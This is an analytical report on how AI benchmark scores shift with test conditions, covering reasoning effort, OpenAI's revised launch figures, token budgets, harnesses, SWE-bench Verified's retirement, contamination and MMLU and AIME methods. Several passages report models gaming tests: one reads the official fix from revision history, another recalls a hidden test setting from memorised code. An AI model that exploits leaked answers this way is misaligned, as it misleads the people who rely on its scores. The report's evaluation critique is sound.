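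GPT-6 Astra's adapter runs on ARC-AGI-3 show this on a small scale. The five scores from low to max effort average 98.7%. If the model really performs equally well at all five levels, selecting the 99.9% under the rule added about 1.2 points. This makes little difference to a reader, because both figures are nearly perfect.

The same amount matters more when scores are close. On DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, the launch table gives GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%. Luck in choosing between two similar effort levels could easily account for a lead of 0.3 points. The effect would roughly cancel if every model were tested at the same number of effort levels, but that isn't always the case. For example, ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. OpenAI does not state which effort levels it tried for the Claude models it tested itself.

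Luck aside, the rule can combine scores from different effort levels, so there may be no single setting at which a customer would get all the scores in GPT-6 Astra's column. The tables also omit the effort level and cost for each score. The word "maximum" is ambiguous on tests where lower is better, such as the hallucination rate. It presumably means the best result, but the highest number would be the worst.

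The highest score across effort settings is the right one for some questions, such as whether a model could carry out a dangerous cyberattack, because an attacker can choose the setting too. Someone who plans to run the model at medium effort needs the score for that setting.

### The figures that changed after publication

OpenAI published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini (2026) compared archived versions for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* and found that several scores had changed. Some had changed again by the next evening. The last column below gives the figures from a later copy of the post.

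| Score | First version | Changes Fortune found | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench tasks | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
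| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's coding score also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%. Its 97.6% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, did not change, so the temporary cuts to the other two models' scores widened its lead. OpenAI made those cuts, and halved the reported hallucination rate, in the version of the post that was online when most readers could first open it.

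Other changes went against GPT-6 Astra. Both Claude models gained on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score doubled, so GPT-6 Astra's 39% went from about seven times Sol's score to a little over three times. OpenAI also restored the less flattering hallucination rate within a day. Together, the changes do not look like a deliberate effort to move every number in GPT-6 Astra's favour.

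An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. The company said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Separate research teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which may explain why corrections arrived late.

Noise could plausibly explain some of the changes. The FrontierMath figures are consistent with a test of about 41 problems, on which Fable 5.1 would have gone from 36 right answers to 32 and then to 34. A model that gets several of the problems right only some of the time could vary that much between runs. But noise does not explain why OpenAI replaced one run's score with another's. The hallucination rates of both OpenAI models fell together and then returned to exactly their first values, which suggests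 that OpenAI changed how it ran or marked the test, though it has not described such a change. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, does not give the number of items in the hallucination test.

The press draft gave GPT-6 Astra an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's adapter run at max effort. The published score of 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI seems to have first used the score from the highest effort setting, then replaced it with the best score from any setting. Both scores are real results, and the change follows the rule in the post. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

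The ExploitBench figure shows why such a rule needs a list of eligible settings. In this test, the model has to build a working attack from each of 20 recent security flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI told Fortune that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the post itself, OpenAI instead calls the 5.5% an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using max effort would not face, and adds that the model scored 11.5% "at similar settings" when it hit fewer limits. Both explanations could be true if the model gets more done in each turn at the unsold level, but OpenAI has not connected them. The main table still has the lower score, which makes the new model's improvement look larger.

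On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity benchmark in the same table, OpenAI instead removed the six-hour time limit for both of its own models, to measure their full abilities. It says this had little effect because the models are fast. Measuring full abilities is a sensible reason to remove a limit, but that reason also applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's 300-turn limit.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are common because the checkpoint, harness and grading are often still shifting in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score. OpenAI (2026) does something similar in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which includes a dated list of revisions. The launch post has no such list, and Fortune had to rely on an outside archive.

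### Bigger token budgets at AISI

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the test stopped it too early. AISI found that a tenfold larger budget produced gains of up to 59% on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack takes many steps.

McFadyen and colleagues examined one of these ranges, called The Last Ones, along with six other benchmarks. They used a generous definition of "still improving", which required a gain of only one percentage point or more for each tenfold increase in tokens. The range has 32 steps, and five models each made five attempts with compaction and up to 100 million tokens. Three models were still improving at that limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. On 71 shorter hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, all ten models were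 still improving.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier set of tests with the security company Irregular, in which success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so larger budgets kept raising the score, but each further point took more tokens than the last. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the larger budget cost about $10 on average, and the expense came from repeating many tasks several times.

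Outside cybersecurity, the benefit varied widely. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the budget testers usually allow on each benchmark, then measured how much a larger one added.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
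| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large.

These curves cannot go down because the researchers counted a right answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in half of the runs on these five benchmarks it also learned whether each answer was correct. This setup is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker usually knows when an attack has worked, but for exam questions it is closer to pass@k than to the single answer a customer would get. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

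AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on one set of shorter cyber tasks, although it knows that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the best models solve nearly all the tasks, so the test can no longer measure how long a task they can handle.

### When more effort does not help

Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that higher reasoning effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. To study effort, they ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high. Each comparison used the same model, harness and benchmark.

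The paper's abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overstates the result because the 21 comparisons include ties. Even without ties, the count would be weak evidence of harm. If higher effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 21 of 36 would go against higher effort about one time in five. For the Claude models, "high" also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The results suggest that a modest amount of extra reasoning did not reliably help the agents of 2025.

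By contrast, results from 2026, which cover newer models and a wider range of settings, mostly show that more reasoning effort improves performance. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on work in a simulated organisation, found that raising effort from low to the highest setting added 26.3 points to Claude Opus 5.5's score and 13.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), more reasoning raised the share of task sequences that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version, though each figure is based on only 20 sequences. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), where agents built statistical models, more effort improved performance on only some measures, and its clearest effect was on the resources the agents used.

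Higher effort can still make a particular model worse. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared default and high effort in six models. Five gained between 2.7 and 5.7 points, but Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. On 28 tasks that required the model to notice a problem nobody had assigned to it, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort it wrote more but used its tools 54 times per run, down from 89. It concentrated on the assigned job and read less of the shared files, where it would have found the other problem.

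A model can also lose some tasks at a higher effort level, even when its total rises. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each level only once, and a split of eight to five can easily happen by chance. On another benchmark, where they repeated runs, they found such losses at about the rate expected by chance. A laboratory that publishes its highest score would report 85.4% here instead of 82.0%, even if the two settings were equally good.

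More effort can also raise a score by giving a model more time to look for the answer, without any gain in ability. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves each program's revision history in place, and the history can contain the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models scored lower at their highest effort settings.

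### One index figure or several

Outside groups that combine many benchmarks into an index also have to decide how to handle reasoning effort. Epoch AI gives each model a single figure on its Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single figure is convenient for tracking how good the best available model has become over time, but it doesn't help a customer choose an effort level.

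Artificial Analysis lists each effort level of GPT-6 Astra separately on its Intelligence Index, with scores of 57 for max, 55 for xhigh and high, 52 for medium and 43 for low. The score drops only two points from max to high, but nine from medium to low. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a launch-day score of 61 for max effort, which should not be mixed with these figures.

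That launch-day score was the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens to reach it but cost more overall, because each token cost 2.5 times as much. On the company's separate index of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra at max effort used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol at max, cost about the same and scored two points higher. A table of scores alone cannot show that the new model was poorer value on the first index and slightly better value on the second.

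A plot of score against cost makes such comparisons easier. The settings worth considering are those for which no other setting is both cheaper and better, and together they form the Pareto frontier. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A ranking by score puts GPT-5 first, but many users would accept three fewer points for that saving.

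The plot also shows whether a score is close to its limit. If the curve is flat at the right-hand end, spending more money would not have changed the score much. If the curve is still rising, the published score depends on where the tester stopped. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, where they could solve harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress between model generations.

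Some apparent savings on these plots depend on information that a normal user lacks. Sun and colleagues tried each task at the lowest effort and retried it at the highest only if the first attempt failed. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 83.0%, and cost 17.4% less than at the highest effort throughout. But the method requires a reliable check of the first answer and gives the model a second attempt, so the result is not comparable with a pass@1 score.

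Dollar costs also go out of date. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release, which moved its results on a cost plot without changing its answers. The choice of unit can change which models look efficient. Kapoor and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.1 on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars.

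## SWE-bench Verified: conditions that changed from release to release

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that AI laboratories used from 2024 to 2026 as their standard measure of coding ability. The laboratories changed the tasks, tools, prompts and reasoning settings between launches, so some of the differences between scores may come from the test conditions rather than from improvements in the models.

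### How the test works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts with an issue (a bug report or request for a change) that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the developers' fix, and must write its own fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how each task is graded. One group of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. A second group checks that the change broke nothing else. The model does not see either group, and it solves the task only if its code passes every test in both.

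Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests checked for something the issue did not mention. OpenAI therefore had software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues.

The new test was attractive because the bugs were real, the marking was automatic and anyone could download the tasks. OpenAI also used it in its Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous capabilities, to help gauge how well models could work on their own. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes how the scores spread from launch posts to sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and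 Denain (2025) called it one of the best public tests of coding agents, but said it was limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

### How the laboratories ran it

The table shows the test conditions for the main scores and omits runs in which the model made several attempts and submitted the best one.

| Release | Tasks in the score | Runs averaged | Tools and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
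| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 500, with 11 counted as failures because they would not run | not stated | command line, file editor and planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 500 | not stated | command line and file editor; reasoning off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 500 | 10 | same two tools; reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 500 | 5 | same two tools; reasoning apparently off |
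| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 500 | 25 | reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 500 | 5 | reasoning on at maximum effort |
| OpenAI o3-mini (January 2025) | 477 | 4 | one attempt per task |
| Google Gemini 3 (November 2025) | apparently 500 | 10 | command line, file tool and a tool for submitting the answer |

OpenAI kept to 477 tasks in later releases, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. One possible exception is a GPT-5 score on all 500 tasks, which the launch notes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 cite from OpenAI's system card.

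Anthropic's launch post for Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated scores from two different task totals. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints the post with its appendix. Eleven tasks were impossible on Anthropic's computers because even the official fix failed the tests. Anthropic counted them as failures in its main score, to match the official leaderboard. It also published a score of 63.7% on the other 489 tasks, which is equivalent to 62.3% of all 500. Leaving out the 11 tasks therefore raised the score by 1.4 points. Anthropic listed them so that outsiders could check this.

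### Which changes matter

Changing the number of runs distorts comparisons between releases the least. Given the variation between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on this benchmark, the standard deviation is 0.3 to 0.8 points for an average of five runs and 0.1 to 0.4 points for an average of 25.

The effect of turning on reasoning is less clear. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude 4* that it reported the highest score with or without reasoning on each benchmark, and for SWE-bench Verified it used the score without reasoning. If Anthropic tested both, reasoning did not help those models on this benchmark. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, found in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* that reasoning added two points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in each of two harnesses. But Verdent used only 100 tasks, so two points is a net gain of two tasks, which could easily be luck.

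Effort made more difference to Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* relays Anthropic's figures, in which Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5 and at high effort beat it by 4.3 points. The models' published scores, 80.9% for Opus and 77.2% for Sonnet, are only 3.7 points apart, so the effort comparison apparently came from different runs or settings.

Prompts also changed between releases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added an instruction to "use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times" and to write tests before attempting the fix. A programmer could copy this instruction but would be unlikely to think of it. Anthropic discloses the addition and calls it minor, but does not report a score without it.

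Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80.8% with the usual prompt, and Anthropic obtained 81.42% with a modified one. Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9%, so the newer model did slightly worse or slightly better than the older one, depending on the prompt. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, an automatically generated timeline, uses the higher score and reports a gain of 0.52 points, which is more precise than the evidence allows.

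Anthropic also published "high compute" scores for several models. Each model made many attempts at each task, software discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and a second model chose among the rest. This method does not use the hidden tests, so it is fairer than pass@k. But customers could not fully reproduce it, because the second model was internal to Anthropic.

| Model | One attempt | High compute | Gain |
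|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (489 tasks) | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points |

These gains are as large as the improvement from one model generation to the next. Comparing Sonnet 4's high-compute score with Sonnet 4.5's ordinary score would make the newer model look three points worse. Under the same conditions, it was 4.5 points better with one attempt and 1.8 points better with high compute.

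Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.2% with a one-million-token context window and 77.2% with a smaller one. Anthropic used the lower figure as its main score because the larger configuration had been involved in recent technical faults.

### The 23 missing tasks

A score on 477 tasks can differ from a score on all 500 even if nothing else changes. Suppose a model solves 80% of 477 tasks, or 381.6 on average over several runs. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set is 381.6/500, or 76.3%. If it would have solved all of them, the score is 404.6/500, or 80.9%. In general, if it would have solved a share t of the missing tasks, its full score is

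(477 × 0.80 + 23 × t) / 500.

The possible range is 4.6 points wide, so a model that scored 78% on all 500 tasks could rank above or below this one.

Running the model on the missing tasks, on computers where they work, would show its score on the full benchmark. Otherwise, a list of the 23 tasks would let outsiders check how often similar models solve them. If similar models solved between 60% and 90% of them, the estimate of the full score would narrow to between 79.1% and 80.5%. Missing tasks distort a score mainly if they are unusually hard or easy, and a task that fails to run because of an incompatible software package need not be either.

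Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports such a check for 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out because they do not run reliably on its computers. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but other models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so not all of them were impossible. When Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's official leaderboard score without the 16 tasks, it fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's missing tasks may have had an equally small effect, but that depends on which tasks they were.

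### How far the harness moves the score

The choice of harness can change a score far more than leaving out 23 tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concluded that no other set-up choice had a larger effect.

Zhang and colleagues collected more examples, some from SWE-bench Verified Mini, a cheaper version with 50 of the 500 tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested models on it in both SWE-Agent, a harness designed for software repair, and a generalist harness.

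| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% |

Scores for another OpenAI model, o4-mini, differed by nearly 48 points between the two harnesses. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points, far too little to explain such gaps. Claude was 22 points ahead of GPT-5 in both harnesses, so using either one for both models would have shown the same lead. Comparing Claude's generalist score with GPT-5's SWE-Agent score would have put GPT-5 12 points ahead.

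These gaps show how much an unsuitable harness can lower a model's score, but a laboratory couldn't necessarily add 34 points to a good result by improving its harness. Grok 4 is a more relevant example for self-reported scores. It scored 58.6% in SWE-Agent, while its developer, xAI, reported 72 to 75% with its own harness.

SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from the data company Scale AI, shows a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, Scale's shared harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The six leading models on the shared-harness leaderboard scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so the 9.5-point difference between harnesses was about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six.

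Zhang and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the harness often matters more than the model. It is suggestive, but the six models were all near the top of the leaderboard, so their scores were bound to be close. Even so, a model that scored 41.0% in SEAL could pass Opus 4.5's 45.9% by moving to a harness that suited it as well as Claude Code suited Claude.

Even scores from two shared harnesses may not be comparable. The Center for AI Safety also runs models on SWE-bench Pro under uniform conditions, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a different harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line. The official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard uses a third, mini-SWE-agent. SWE-bench's maintainers give each configuration a version number and say they do not tune it for higher scores.

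### Epoch AI's re-run

In February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to the harness, environments and token limits of its own test and reran important models. According to its changelog for 12 February, performance improved "significantly". The models had not changed, so their earlier scores had understated what they could do. Epoch AI does not give the gain for each model or separate the effects of the three changes, so the improvement cannot be credited to the better environments alone.

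The new harness is a compromise between identical conditions and conditions tailored to each model. Every model gets the same basic loop, a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, so it can use the more familiar kind. The prompt instructs the model not to change the project's tests, because a sensible redesign of the code could otherwise fail the official tests. The prompt also states the token budget, and the harness reports how many tokens remain after each turn.

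Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's revision history that comes after the issue. Otherwise a model could look up the human fix, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in the original version of SWE-bench Pro.

After the upgrade, Epoch AI numbered the new version 2.0.0 and removed older results from its default graph so that readers would not mistake the effect of the new conditions for progress. The next day it added results from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as separate harnesses. It has since recorded smaller changes, noting whether each should affect existing scores. The laboratories also disclosed many of their changes, but in footnotes to separate launch announcements, so a reader has to piece the history together.

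### Ordinary reasons for the changes

Most of these changes have plausible explanations other than a search for the most flattering score. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's use of 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini to infrastructure problems, and Anthropic's 11 impossible tasks had the same cause. Some old projects need software packages that no longer work together, and some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic later got all 500 tasks to run, which improved the test but made the new scores slightly different from the old ones.

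The number of runs can depend on the launch schedule. If a laboratory plans ten runs and a server failure spoils three of them in the last week, its staff may report an average of five rather than delay the release. This does little harm if they choose which runs to drop before seeing the scores.

Laboratories also train models to use particular tools, and a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. Anthropic describes an editing tool, built for an earlier Claude model, that replaces a piece of text only if it appears exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the model gets an error message and can try again. A model trained with this tool learns to quote enough of the file to identify the right place. Similarly, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's models gained up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when testers used OpenAI's newer Responses API. Keeping the tools of 2024 would have made the test more consistent,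 but less representative of how people used the models of 2026.

SWE-bench Verified scores obtained under different conditions are not comparable, but a laboratory can keep its comparisons valid by retesting the old model whenever it changes the conditions. Anthropic did this at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it tested the previous Sonnet with the same simple harness. Retesting rivals' models is harder, and laboratories often copy rivals' scores into their launch tables instead. Anthropic warns in its notes on Claude 4 that the OpenAI scores shown there cover only 477 tasks.

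### Why OpenAI retired the test

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the test.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task, for example, was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another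 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For one of these, the tests covered three bugs in a mathematics program, but the description included only one.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks contained errors. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably.

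OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. The projects and their fixes are public, and companies train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some official fixes or task descriptions. Gemini reproduced one fix almost exactly from only the task's identification number. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

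This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. It also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting the task didn't mention, called `edit_only`, and the model's private reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

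Later scores strengthen the suspicion. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September, in the plain mini-SWE-agent harness. Claude Opus 5 therefore failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. The scores alone don't show whether it remembered some of the hidden requirements, was better than older models at guessing what a project's developers would do, or benefited from repairs the benchmark's maintainers may have made to some tasks. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark, because the best scores are too close to 100% to separate the top models.

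The tests can also be too lenient. The evaluation group METR paid maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review fixes by five AI models for 95 of the 500 issues. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. A score of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how often a project could use the model's work unchanged.

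OpenAI's case for retiring SWE-bench Verified is sound whatever its motive, because it published specific examples that anyone could check and its evidence of contamination began with its own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been* suggested a possible strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-weight models. Anthropic held the record, 80.9%, when OpenAI abandoned the test.

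### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its tasks are longer and OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this test too, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders could not recalculate old scores using only the valid tasks.

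Laboratories had already begun to add warnings to their scores but, as Ganhotra points out, they kept publishing them. OpenAI added a note to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro result that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic reported that its own checks had flagged some problems in both tests.

On 22 September Scale released a second version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 checked public tasks, according to Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. If OpenAI was right that 30% of the original 731 tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound, so Scale must have repaired or replaced many of the others or disagreed that they were broken. Claude Opus 5.5 came out the same day with a reported score of 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro. A month later, Scale had added no results to its shared-harness leaderboard since 9 July, so the leaderboard had no score for the new model to compare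 with the reported one.

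## MMLU and AIME: prompts, repeated votes and tools

Question-and-answer tests need far less software than SWE-bench, but the laboratory still chooses the prompt, how many answers to collect and whether the model may use tools. These choices determined which model scored higher in two well-known comparisons, one on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in 2023 and one on AIME, a mathematics contest, in 2025.

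### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

On 6 December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. On its product page, Google listed the score beside 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the previous record holder. Google noted in a footnote that the older models' results used "different prompting techniques".

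GPT-4's score came from a single answer to each question, given after a five-shot prompt, which shows the model five sample questions with their answers. For Gemini Ultra, Google collected 32 chains of thought per question, or attempts in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), Google's technical report, gives scores for both models under four methods.

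| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| One answer without written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought, with a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads in the first three rows, and Gemini Ultra leads only in the last, which uses a method Google developed and called "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". If enough of the 32 attempts agree, their most common answer counts. Otherwise, the tester uses the answer the model gives without written reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of validation questions.

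Gemini Ultra did best when the vote was used where its 32 attempts agreed and the plain answer where they disagreed. This combination scored 6 points higher than the plain answer alone and 5 points higher than voting alone, which was possible because the two methods failed on different questions. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with or without the fallback to the plain answer.

Google disclosed this in the report and tested GPT-4 the same way. But the product page compared Gemini Ultra's score under its best method with GPT-4's five-shot score, although Google had measured GPT-4 at 87.29% with that method. Google's rule for the page was to run its own tests of GPT-4 only where OpenAI had not published a score. The rule is reasonable, but here it widened Gemini Ultra's lead from under 3 points to 3.6.

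The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts also depends on the method. Its exact score was 90.04%, only 0.24 points above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators estimated for experts. That margin is about the same size as the score's standard error, which is about 0.25 points because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. With the five-shot prompt, the model scored 6 points below the experts.

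In *Gemini 1.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted the problem with the MMLU comparison and wondered when users would be able to turn on the 32-sample method in the product. Someone who asked Gemini Ultra a question once would get performance closer to its 84% score.

Repeated votes also raised Gemini Ultra's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. It scored 59.4% with one answer and 62.4% with a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% with one answer. The technical report's introduction uses the 62.4% and gives a lead of more than 5 points. The public announcement and product page use the 59.4%, which is the fair comparison and gives a lead of 2.6 points. In business subjects, Gemini Ultra was 2.6 points behind GPT-4V with one answer and 3.4 points ahead with the vote.

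### OpenAI's changing method on AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two 15-problem papers a year, so a full year's contest makes a benchmark of only 30 problems. Every answer is a whole number, which makes it easy to count votes across a model's repeated answers.

*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's 2024 introduction of its o1 model, reports three scores for the model on that year's AIME. o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000 answers. OpenAI noted that the last score, 13.9 out of 15, would place o1 among the top 500 students in the country. Students submit only one answer per problem, though, and under that condition o1 averaged 11.1.

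OpenAI labelled these methods in its bar charts, where the solid part of each bar showed pass@1 and the shaded part showed the gain from 64 votes. But according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, readers commonly missed what the shading meant.

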